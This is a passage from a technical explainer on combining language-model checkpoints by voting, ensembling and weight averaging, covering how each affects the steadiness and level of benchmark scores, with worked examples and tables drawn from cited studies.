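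An odd number of checkpoints prevents ties between two options, but with four options, five checkpoints can still split two, two and one. An evaluator can require more than half of the checkpoints to agree, so that at most one answer can win. A proof about odd-sized ensembles in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this condition. An evaluator can instead use a plurality vote, where the answer with the most votes wins. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the two rules on ensembles of five different language models. Across ten benchmarks, the individual models averaged 65.5%, the majority rule scored 72.4% and plurality scored 78.1%. The majority rule scored lower than plurality because it marks a question wrong when no answer has a majority. Most papers write only "majority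 vote", so a reader often can't tell which rule produced a score.

Evaluators can also combine voting with averaging. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), an answer wins if at least two of the three models choose it. If all three disagree, the answer with the highest mean probability wins.

### Why free-form answers are harder

Voting requires answers that can be matched, so Nishida and colleagues used it only for multiple-choice, inference and examination tasks, where the model picks from a few fixed options. In open-ended mathematics, one checkpoint may write 1/√3 and another √3/3. A program has to identify these as equal before it can count them as the same answer, and *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that such comparisons sometimes take as long as generating the answers.

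One solution is to group equivalent answers and count the answers in each group. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), an entry to a question-answering competition, does this with checkpoints from many training trials. The team also searched for the combination of checkpoints that scored best, and found that this search caused a large gap between its own test results and the competition's. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes another solution, which is to show all the answers to a language model and ask it to choose the most consistent one. This limits the number of answers to what fits in the model's input, and adds the judging model's errors to the measurement.

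Neither approach suits translation, where two good versions of a sentence rarely match. Translation systems usually average next-token probabilities instead, as *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) notes. Every checkpoint reads the same text so far, *x*, and gives a probability to each token *y* in the vocabulary. The program averages these,

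$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(y \mid x),$$

picks a token from the averaged distribution, adds it to the shared text and repeats.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, describe what this requires. The models must share a vocabulary, as checkpoints from one run do. Each token takes *n* forward passes, one through each model, and each model needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far. Running the models on separate devices helps only a little, because the devices have to exchange results after every token.

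Fu and colleagues also found that a program can pick one model at random for each token and sample from that model alone, and the token will have the same distribution as one sampled from the full average. In their tests, this ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than ordinary ensembling. It works only when the evaluator samples tokens, because greedy decoding depends on the full average and so still needs all *n* passes.

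### What an ensemble costs

In deployment, an ensemble takes much more computation than an averaged model. Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016), in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, compared the two on a translation model using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| System | BLEU | Words per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single checkpoint | 49.68 | about 860 | 301 MB |
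| Ensemble of last 4 | 51.38 | about 200 | 2.1 GB |
| Weight average of last 4 | 51.13 | about 860 | 301 MB |
| Weight average of last 8 | 51.35 | about 860 | 301 MB |

Averaging eight checkpoints gave almost the same quality as the ensemble at over four times the speed. The researchers later traced the gains from both methods to Adadelta, the optimiser they had used. With Adam, single checkpoints were better and combining them seemed unnecessary, so the table is better evidence about speed than about quality.

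Voting takes less compute than checkpoint averaging for following a training run if developers already test every raw checkpoint, as they often do, and save the answer to each question as well as the total score. They can then compute a vote over any window by counting the saved answers, whereas averaging requires running the benchmark again for each point on the curve. But if a developer wants only one steady score at the end of a run, voting over a window of 20 checkpoints takes 20 evaluations, while the averaged model takes one.

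Stored answers also take up little space. Four option probabilities for every MMLU question fill about 220 kilobytes, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a 13B checkpoint. The developer can delete the weights and still try other windows and tie rules later. Next-token averaging needs the weights, because all the checkpoints have to continue the same text together.

### What voting does to a single question

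Take a question with two options, and suppose that each checkpoint answers it correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. For an odd number *n* of checkpoints, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With five checkpoints and *p* = 0.7, the chance of exactly three correct answers is 30.9%, of four is 36.0%, and of five is 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, these chances are 23.0%, 7.7%, and 1.0%, so the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

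Voting reduces the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), from 0.210 to 0.136 on the easier question and from 0.240 to 0.217 on the harder one. Both scores become steadier, but on the harder question this is because the ensemble gives the wrong answer more often, which also lowers the expected score.

Whether voting raises or lowers the score on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. If 60% of the questions are like the easier one and 40% are like the harder one, voting raises the score from a single-checkpoint average of 58.0% to 62.9%. If 30% are like the easier one and 70% are like the harder one, voting lowers the score from 49.0% to 47.3%.

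Mattei and Garreau observed this split in an image classifier that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. They made many variants of one network by randomly switching off parts of it, and averaged the variants' outputs. As they added variants, accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the others. Over all 443 test images, accuracy showed no clear trend, while cross-entropy fell steadily.

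When there are more than two options, voting can help even if each checkpoint is right less than half the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that, as the number of independent votes grows, a plurality vote becomes certain to pick the likeliest answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If *p* is 0.4 and the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, five checkpoints with random tie-breaking are right 50.9% of the time, compared with 31.7% if all the wrong answers fall on one option. With the errors spread evenly, the variance rises from 0.240 for a single checkpoint to 0.250 for the vote, so voting here improves the score but makes it slightly less steady.

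The expected score of a majority vote does not generally correspond to the average score of its members, although Nishida and colleagues state that it does. For example, five checkpoints that each average 70% can produce a vote that scores 83.7%. The two scores do match in special cases, such as two checkpoints with ties broken by a coin toss, or checkpoints that always give identical answers.

Nishida and colleagues use this incorrect statement to extend their mathematical argument for steadier scores from averaging to voting, so the argument covers only averaging. Voting can magnify a change that all the checkpoints share. If *p* rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on a two-option question, the expected score of a five-checkpoint vote rises from 40.7% to 59.3%. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether voting steadies real benchmark scores, and it did in experiments on the LLM-jp models.

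### When checkpoints make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that checkpoints make mistakes independently. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so they often make the same mistakes. Suppose that with probability *c* all five checkpoints give the same answer, and that otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two of them is then *c*, and the vote is right with probability *cp* + (1 − *c*)*P*₅(*p*).

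| Correlation | Vote right, *p* = 0.7 | Variance | Vote right, *p* = 0.4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 0.136 | 31.7% | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 76.8% | 0.178 | 35.9% | 0.230 |
| 0.9 | 71.4% | 0.204 | 39.2% | 0.238 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.210 | 40.0% | 0.240 |

The more correlated the checkpoints are, the less voting helps on the easier question, hurts on the harder one, and reduces variance on both. At a correlation of 0.9, a vote of five checkpoints gives almost the same results as a single checkpoint.

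Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, measured how similar such models can be. They trained image classifiers on an ordinary schedule and saved copies at regular intervals. The last three copies, all saved after the learning rate had dropped, had highly correlated outputs. For the largest network on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), averaging the predictions of these ordinary copies gave an error of 19.30%, no better than the single model's 19.25%. Huang and colleagues then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate and saved a copy at the end of each cycle. These copies were less alike, and their ensemble had an error of 17.41%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, averaging ordinary copies did help another network, cutting its error from 46.50% to 43.69%.

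This suggests that voting should help more in the stable phase, when the weights still change a lot, than late in the decay phase. Wider spacing should also make the checkpoints less alike, but it adds older, weaker ones. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) and *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) describe this trade-off for copies from a single run.

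Adding more votes does not correct some errors. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) had language models solve the same mathematics problems many times and found that the solutions fell into a few clusters, each with its own final answer. The vote picks the most stable cluster, even if the correct answer is in a smaller one. They sampled from one model at a time, but neighbouring checkpoints probably share many of these stable errors because they are so similar.

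### From small networks to language models

Researchers have built ensembles from a single training run since at least 1998, when Swann and Allinson did so, and translation teams were using the method by 2016. In *Checkpoint Ensembles*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2017) studied it as a general technique. They kept the checkpoints with the best validation scores, whether or not they were consecutive, and averaged their predicted probabilities. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the single best checkpoint.

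| Method | Reuters news topics | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the checkpoints' predictions | +1.1 to +1.4 | +1.9 to +2.3 |
| Averaging the checkpoints' weights | +0.2 to +0.5 | −1.8 to −0.8 |
| Averaging predictions from five separate runs | +1.5 to +2.6 | +3.7 to +4.8 |

The checkpoint ensemble gave part of the benefit of training five networks, and it clearly beat weight averaging. That ranking may not hold for language models. These networks were small, and their checkpoints were saved a full pass through the training data apart, so the weights may have been too different to average well.

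In *A Comparable Study on Model Averaging, Ensembling and Reranking in NMT* (2018), Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared three ways to combine models: checkpoint averaging at the level of parameters, ensembling at the level of words, and reranking finished translations at the level of sentences. None requires retraining, and the researchers report significant improvements over their baseline.

Developers can also combine averaging and ensembling. *The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System* (2017) supports ensembles in which each member is the weight average of a group of checkpoints. In *Ensemble of Averages* (2022), Arpit, Wang and colleagues trained six image classifiers independently and kept a moving average of each one's weights. They then combined the six averaged models by averaging their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

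They tested the method on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, using pictures from a location that the models had not seen in training. During training, they tracked the rank correlation between accuracy at familiar locations and accuracy at the new one. A high correlation means that a developer can use the familiar locations to choose a good checkpoint. Averaging the models within each run before ensembling them raised the correlation from 0.48 to 1, from 0.17 to 0.95 and from 0.08 to 0.61 at three locations, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.38 at the fourth. Combining six separate runs was therefore not enough by itself to remove the instability. Six pretraining runs would be far too expensive for a large language model, but a developer with 20 checkpoints from one run could average them in five groups of four and combine the predictions of the five averaged models by vote.

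Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. They drew eight answers per problem from each checkpoint and took the most common of the 64. Compared with drawing all 64 answers from the final checkpoint, this raised the score by more than 8 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by more than 7 on two similar tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 points is two or three problems. The experiment measured accuracy, not steadiness, but it shows how much checkpoints from one run can differ. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, the final checkpoint solved 39.7%, while 58.7% were solved by at least one checkpoint during training.

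## Why should averaging make scores steadier?

There are two published arguments for expecting averaged checkpoints to give a steadier curve. Nishida and colleagues argue that an averaged model should score about the mean of its checkpoints' scores, and that a moving mean changes less from point to point than the raw series does. In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues argue that averaging the weights cancels part of the parameter noise.

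### From averaged weights to averaged scores

Let *L*(θ) be the expected score of a model with weights θ, meaning its mean score over many sampled answers, and let θ̄ be the uniform average of the *n* checkpoints in a window. If the checkpoints lie close together, *L* is nearly a straight-line function of the weights across the window. Each checkpoint's score is then approximately

$$L(\theta_i) \approx L(\bar\theta) + (\theta_i - \bar\theta)^\top \nabla L(\bar\theta).$$

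The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the expected score changes with each weight. The last term therefore estimates how many points checkpoint *i* gains or loses by lying away from the average. Now add up this expression for all *n* checkpoints. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the gradient terms cancel and leave

$$L(\bar\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(\theta_i).$$

The averaged model thus scores about the mean of the window. When the window moves forward by one checkpoint, that mean changes by the average of *n* raw changes:

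$$\frac{(L_{t+1}-L_t) + (L_t-L_{t-1}) + \cdots + (L_{t-n+2}-L_{t-n+1})}{n}.$$

The last step uses the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. For example, a rise of 3 points followed by a fall of 2 is a net change of 1, but the absolute changes add up to 5. Each change in the averaged curve is therefore no larger than the average absolute change in the raw scores it covers. Taking the mean over the whole run gives MTV(averaged) ≤ MTV(raw).

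The scores 40, 43, 41, 44, 42 and 45 have an MTV of 2.6. The means of neighbouring pairs are 41.5, 42, 42.5, 43 and 43.5, with an MTV of 0.5. But for the steadily rising scores 40, 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45, the MTV is 1 both before and after averaging. All of the reduction comes from rises and falls that cancel, and we can't use the inequality to estimate how much they will cancel.

The proof also has a small gap at the ends of the series. The scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 have an MTV of 1/3, while their pair means, 0, 0.5 and 1, have an MTV of 1/2. The total change is 1 in both series, but averaging leaves two transitions to divide by instead of three. With *m* checkpoints and a window of *n*, the averaged MTV can exceed the raw one by a factor of at most (*m* − 1)/(*m* − *n*), which is about 1.24 for 100 checkpoints and a window of 20. The gap matters little when the raw scores swing back and forth.

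### How good is the straight-line approximation?

The inequality holds for the moving average of any series. Only the approximation before it, that the averaged model scores about the window's mean, concerns language models. If that approximation were exact, a developer could get the same curve by averaging the checkpoints' scores, without building any averaged models. Any benefit of weight averaging beyond score averaging must therefore come from the curvature that this first-order approximation leaves out. There is probably some benefit, since Nishida and colleagues' averaged models mostly scored higher than the raw checkpoints.

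Nishida and colleagues justify this approximation by the small change in weights between adjacent checkpoints late in pretraining. But the approximation has to hold across the whole window, and 20 checkpoints of their 13B model span 19,000 training steps.

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) ran a related test in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, using loss instead of benchmark scores. They trained small models with NanoChat, an open-source training program, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between the final raw checkpoint and an average of recent ones. If the loss changed linearly, the best point would be at one end. Over five runs, the best point they tested was 40% of the way to the average. The loss there was about 0.0008 bits per byte lower than at the raw checkpoint, while the loss at the average itself was about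 0.0007 higher. The bend in the curve is small in absolute terms but as large as the effect of averaging.

Exact-match scores complicate this further because each answer scores either 0 or 1. If the model samples its answers, the expected score is still smooth, since the probability of a correct answer changes gradually with the weights. With greedy decoding, the score jumps whenever a different answer becomes the most probable.

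Suppose that on a two-option question, three checkpoints give the correct answer probabilities of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.40, and the averaged model gives it 0.48. If the models sample their answers, the checkpoints' mean expected score is 0.48, the same as the averaged model's. If they decode greedily, the checkpoints score 1, 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.67, while the averaged model scores 0. Over thousands of questions, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the averaged model's score is a more credible approximation of the checkpoints' mean score on a whole benchmark than on one question.

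The argument also applies only to expected scores. Measured scores include measurement noise too, and testing one averaged model produces about as much of that noise as testing one raw checkpoint.

### How much parameter noise does averaging remove?

In Wang and colleagues' model of parameter noise, the average of *n* checkpoints is the mean of *n* points on the central path of training plus the mean of their random displacements. If the displacements are independent and each has variance Σ, their mean has variance Σ/*n*. (For a single weight, Σ is a number. For the whole model, it is a matrix.)

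Neighbouring checkpoints may share some of their noise, however. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair, so with an average correlation of ρ between displacements,

$$\text{Var}(\bar\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n^2}\bigl[n\Sigma + n(n-1)\rho\Sigma\bigr] = \frac{\Sigma}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For ten checkpoints, 10% of the variance remains if ρ is 0, and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The corresponding standard deviations are 32% and 74% of the original. The table shows the remaining share of the variance for other combinations.

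| Average correlation | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 19% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90.5% |

With an average correlation of 0.5, averaging can remove at most half of the variance, however many checkpoints are used. Averaging ten such checkpoints reduces the noise only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would.

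These figures assume uniform coefficients. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, show more generally that if the noise is uncorrelated, the share that remains is the sum of the squared coefficients. For an average of five checkpoints, 20% of the noise remains with uniform coefficients, 22% with the exponential ones (α = 0.2), 24% with linearly rising ones and 28% with Tian and colleagues' 1 − √ profile. Uniform coefficients remove the most noise, but the choice of coefficients matters much less than how correlated the noise is.

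The variance formula describes weights, so applying it to scores requires the straight-line approximation. If a score changes in proportion to the displacement, averaging reduces its variance by the same fraction as the variance of the weights. Only the correlation in the directions that affect the score then matters. We can therefore use the formula and the approximation together to predict how much steadier the scores should become.

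The prediction also depends on what counts as noise. Wang, Shen and colleagues define the central path as the mean over many imagined repeats of the same run. Under that definition, every checkpoint in a run can share some of the noise, such as the effect of the order in which the model saw the data. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that averaging within one run cannot remove this shared noise. They trained several branches from one checkpoint, each with a slightly different recipe, and averaged the checkpoints within each branch. Mixing the averages from two branches gave a lower validation loss than either average alone, which suggests that differences between the branches remained after averaging. Averaging can therefore produce a smooth curve that still sits above or below the curve a repeat of the run would give.

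### Why spacing matters

The correlation between checkpoints should fall as they get further apart, because later updates gradually replace the effects of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 12.5 billion tokens and conclude that the noise is effectively uncorrelated at this spacing. They did not measure the correlation, but rely on a theoretical result from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) that correlation decays exponentially during training.

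Mandt and colleagues studied plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η, after it has settled around a minimum of the loss. In a direction where the loss has curvature *a*, the correlation between weights *k* steps apart is

$$\rho_k = e^{-\eta a k}.$$

Noise therefore disappears quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. In Wen and colleagues' picture of a river valley, checkpoints might be far enough apart for their noise to be uncorrelated across the steep hillsides but not along the valley floor. Pretraining is also more complicated than the situation the formula describes, because the model is still moving downstream and the optimiser is usually a variant of Adam.

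A rough limit comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that with the AdamW optimiser, the weights are a running average of past updates. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ in language model training. *MaP* also uses 0.1, with a peak learning rate of 0.000374, so the average reaches back about 27,000 steps, while the checkpoints are only 750 to 780 steps apart.

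If only weight decay erased noise, neighbouring checkpoints would have a correlation of about 0.97. The average correlation among ten of them would be about 0.90, and averaging would leave 91% of the variance. This is close to a worst case, because curvature also pulls displaced weights back. The true share left after averaging ten checkpoints is probably between 10% and 91%, and we can't conclude that it is near 10% just because the checkpoints are many tokens apart.

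Image generation provides indirect evidence that checkpoints share noise. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that improves images by pushing a model's prediction away from a weaker model's. They reasoned that if the weaker model is an earlier checkpoint of the same run, the two share some errors, so their predictions differ less and the difference needs more amplification. In their experiments, using an earlier checkpoint required more amplification than using a separately trained model.

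If correlation falls with distance, the length of the window matters more than the number of checkpoints in it. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for checkpoints 4 billion tokens apart and halves with every further 4 billion.

| Checkpoints | Spacing (tokens) | Training covered (tokens) | Variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4B | 36B | 26% |
| 4 | 12B | 36B | 30% |
| 10 | 12B | 108B | 13% |

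Averaging ten checkpoints over the same 36 billion tokens removes hardly more noise than averaging four, because the extra ones closely resemble those already in the average. Tripling the spacing halves the remaining variance, but it also increases the lag by including older weights. Both effects fit Tian and colleagues' finding that window length affects scores more than the number of checkpoints does. SK Telecom's six checkpoints of A.X K2 span just 125 steps, so averaging them can remove only noise that changes within that span.

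### Why overlapping windows make MTV look better

Developers usually move the window forward one checkpoint at a time, so consecutive averages share all but one of their checkpoints. The change from one average to the next depends only on the checkpoint that enters and the one that leaves:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} - \bar\theta_t = \frac{\theta_{t+1} - \theta_{t-n+1}}{n}.$$

If the noise is independent across checkpoints, the difference in the numerator is as noisy as the difference between two neighbouring raw checkpoints. Dividing by *n* makes the step-to-step change *n* times smaller, although the standard deviation of the average shrinks only by a factor of the square root of *n*. To first order, the same holds for scores.

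| Window | Checkpoints shared by consecutive averages | Reduction in step-to-step change | Reduction in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 80% | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 20 | 95% | 20 times | 4.5 times |

For example, in an otherwise flat run, one lucky checkpoint might score 4 points too high. The raw curve rises by 4 points and then falls by 4. With a window of 20, the averaged curve rises by 0.2 points, stays there for 20 checkpoints and then falls by 0.2. Total movement is 20 times smaller, but the error now affects 20 checkpoints instead of one. A developer who reads a twentyfold fall in MTV as a twentyfold gain in reliability would overestimate the gain by a factor of about 4.5.

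Averaging reduces the step-to-step change more than the standard deviation, and correlated noise makes this mismatch slightly worse. If the noise in neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further checkpoint between them, a window of 20 cuts the step-to-step change by a factor of 14 but the standard deviation by a factor of only 2.7.

The standard deviation of the scores is therefore a better guide than MTV, although overlap affects it a little too. If the noise is independent, the standard deviation across 100 overlapping averages with a window of 20 is about 9% too low, because nearby averages are similar. The standard deviations that Nishida and colleagues report fell by a factor much smaller than the square root of *n*. Correlated noise could explain this, but so could the long-term trend, which averaging does not remove.

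Overlap also affects Kendall's tau. A chance run of good checkpoints raises many consecutive averages, which can look like steady progress. Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for the tau of a 1B model on HumanEval, using averages of five checkpoints and repeated sampling of answers. The standard test for tau assumes independent points, so its p-values tend to be too small when the averages overlap.

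Non-overlapping windows avoid the problem because no checkpoint counts twice. For example, a developer can average checkpoints 1 to 20, then 21 to 40. If the noise is independent, the change between consecutive averages then shrinks by a factor of the square root of *n*, just as the standard deviation does. Mandt and colleagues, who used averages as random samples, likewise kept only one average per window length because overlapping averages are strongly correlated.

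The drawback is that 100 checkpoints give only five separate averages, and so only four changes, while a moving window gives 81 averages. A compromise is to plot the moving average but measure changes between points 20 checkpoints apart. This gives 61 comparisons, each between two windows that share no checkpoints, although the comparisons are not independent of one another. Changes in the raw scores should also be measured between checkpoints 20 apart, because a model usually improves more over 20 spacings than over one.

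## Why can an averaged model score higher than the checkpoints in it?

Averaged models often score higher than the mean of their checkpoints' scores because the loss has an upward curve around good weights. If scores changed linearly with the weights, the two would be equal. When checkpoints are scattered around a low point in the loss, their average lies nearer that point than most of them do.

### Averaging inside a bowl

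Li and colleagues at ByteDance, in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, approximate the loss near its lowest point θ* by a bowl:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at the bottom is zero. In such a bowl, the mean loss of *n* checkpoints exceeds the loss of their average by

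$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta_i) - L(\bar\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^\top H(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

The right-hand side measures how widely the checkpoints spread around their average, giving more weight to directions in which the loss curves more sharply. If the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction, this quantity cannot be negative, so the averaged model's loss is never higher than the mean loss of its members.

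Two examples with a single weight θ and a loss of θ²/2 show how much the gain from averaging can vary. In the first, four checkpoints are scattered around the minimum at θ = 0. In the second, four checkpoints move steadily towards it.

| Checkpoints, oldest to newest | Mean loss | Best checkpoint | Newest checkpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.8, 0.6, −1.2 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.005 |
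| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.125 |

The scattered checkpoints average to −0.1, which has a far lower loss than any of them. The drifting checkpoints average to 2.5, which has a lower loss than their mean loss, as the formula guarantees, but a much higher loss than the newest checkpoint. The extra loss is due to lag, because averaging has pulled an improving model back towards its older weights.

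Li and colleagues stress that averaging works best when the checkpoints' deviations from the bottom, δᵢ = θᵢ − θ*, point in opposing directions. They derive the condition

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H\delta_j < (n-1)\sum_i \delta_i^\top H\delta_i$$

for the average to beat the mean loss, and note that negative terms on the left make it easier to satisfy. But in an upward-curving bowl, the condition holds whenever the checkpoints differ in a curved direction. In the drifting example, all the deviations point the same way, the left side is 70 and the right side is 90, so the average still beats the mean. Opposing deviations make the gain larger, but they aren't needed for there to be a gain.

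The same argument applies to a benchmark if its expected score forms a hill where the loss forms a bowl. Li and colleagues looked for such a hill by plotting checkpoints of their 13B model against two parameters from one layer, with contour lines for the MMLU score. The average often lay closer to the high-scoring region than many individual checkpoints. Because the plot covers only two of the model's 13 billion parameters, it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

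### Beating every checkpoint at once

A checkpoint with billions of weights is a little too high in some directions and a little too low in others. Across so many directions, these errors add up to nearly the same total distance from the lowest-loss point for every checkpoint, whereas a checkpoint with one weight could land near that point by luck. Averaging cancels some of the errors, so the average can have a lower loss than every checkpoint in it.

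In *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023) describe how training at a constant learning rate stops approaching the minimum and circles it, at a distance proportional to the square root of the rate. The deviations from the minimum of two checkpoints far apart in the run are nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. The average of the two checkpoints is therefore closer to the minimum by a factor of √2, and its excess loss is half as large. Averaging *n* checkpoints with independent deviations divides the excess loss by *n*.

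The effect was large in an image recognition experiment. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 for 300 passes through the data without lowering the learning rate. Individual checkpoints reached about 65% accuracy, while a model made by averaging the weights of the checkpoints from pass 140 onwards reached 81.7%. The same type of network reached 80.8% when trained for 200 passes with a conventional falling learning rate.

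Izmailov and colleagues offer a second explanation. The training loss and the test error are lowest at slightly different weights, and this mismatch should affect weights in the middle of a wide, flat region less than weights at its edge. In one of their networks, the average had a slightly higher training loss than the conventionally trained weights but a lower test error. *A.X K2 Technical Report* also credits averaging with finding a flatter region. This explanation probably matters less in pretraining, where a model trains on most of its text only once or a few times and has less chance to overfit. Reducing noise lowers the loss on both training and test text.

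### Noise against lag

Real checkpoints both scatter and drift. In the river valley that Wen and colleagues describe, they scatter across the steep sides while they drift along the floor. Suppose that noise raises a raw checkpoint's loss by *E* above the valley floor, that the floor drops by *p* from one checkpoint to the next, and that the noise in different checkpoints is independent. The average of *n* checkpoints then has an expected loss of

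$$\frac{E}{n} + \frac{p(n-1)}{2}$$

above the floor at the newest checkpoint. The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the lag. The table uses invented values, with *E* = 0.02 throughout and progress ten times faster early in training than late.

| Checkpoints averaged | Early, *p* = 0.004 | Late, *p* = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.0107 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 0.0200 | 0.0038 |
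| 20 | 0.0390 | 0.0048 |

The best window is about √(2*E*/*p*) checkpoints, which is 3 early in training and 10 late. Averaging more than 2*E*/*p* checkpoints gives a higher loss than using the newest checkpoint alone, and early in training that limit is 10. This simple model reproduces the pattern in ByteDance's tests, where long windows hurt early in training and helped later. It also predicts smaller gains once the learning rate has fallen, because *E* is then small. The measured balance between *E* and *p* varies with the model and the stage of training.

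### Averaging as simulated decay

A uniform average applies the later changes in its window at falling strength, much as a decay phase would. With changes *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ between four checkpoints, it is

$$\bar\theta = \theta_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_3.$$

In the scattered example, the changes are −1.8, 1.4 and −1.8, so the average is 1 − 1.35 + 0.70 − 0.45 = −0.1. The raw run overshoots the bottom at each step, and shrinking the steps makes it end closer to the bottom. Tian and colleagues built WSM on this correspondence, which they derive by treating the updates as independent and ignoring the optimiser's internal state.

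Learning rate decay makes the model lag too, just as averaging does. In the drifting example, each change is −1. Shrinking the three changes to three quarters, a half and a quarter of their size leaves the model at 2.5, whether the developer does it by averaging or by lowering the learning rate. A decay phase slows progress along the valley but reduces noise across it.

Sandler and colleagues had found this link in image recognition. If the gradient for a given batch hardly changes over the window, a uniform average over every step matches a run whose learning rate falls linearly, and the midpoint of two checkpoints matches a run at half the learning rate. They tested this on ImageNet by branching from a constant-rate run and training with the matching schedule. The branches and the averages had very similar accuracy, although they ended at different weights.

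They also simulated a loss with one steep direction and another that was much shallower. Training at a lower learning rate throughout reduced the noise but slowed progress in the shallow direction. Training at the higher rate and averaging the checkpoints reduced the noise without that slowdown. This suggests why averaging suits a long stable phase. The run keeps moving quickly in the shallow direction, and the developer removes the noise in the steep direction only from the copy being tested.

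### Comparing averages with raw and decayed models

Li and colleagues measured how much averaging improved on raw checkpoints in the stable phase of training for several mixture-of-experts models. On HumanEval, averaging raised the 13B model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and a 100B model's from 54.3 to 61.6. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the models solved about 9 and 12 more. The researchers present HumanEval as an example of large improvements, so other benchmarks may have gained less, and part of the difference could come from an unlucky raw checkpoint. Scores rose across many tasks and model sizes, but the larger models gained less on some benchmarks, such as the reasoning collection BBH, which the researchers attribute to scores already near their ceiling.

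They then tested whether averaging could replace a decay phase. They split the 13B model's run after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained two branches for another 250 billion tokens each, one with a constant learning rate and the other with a decaying one. Early on, averages of checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored well above both the raw checkpoints and the decaying branch. By the end, the two methods scored about the same. The early lead makes sense because a decay phase that has just begun has removed little noise, while an average can remove much of it immediately.

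Tian and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their 16.3B model. They started both branches from a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and continued training on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

| Category | Real decay | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.06 | 70.22 |
| Language modelling | 67.78 | 68.67 |
| Mathematics | 57.49 | 58.81 |
| Code | 64.88 | 65.58 |
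| Professional knowledge | 53.46 | 56.04 |
| Overall | 62.67 | 63.95 |

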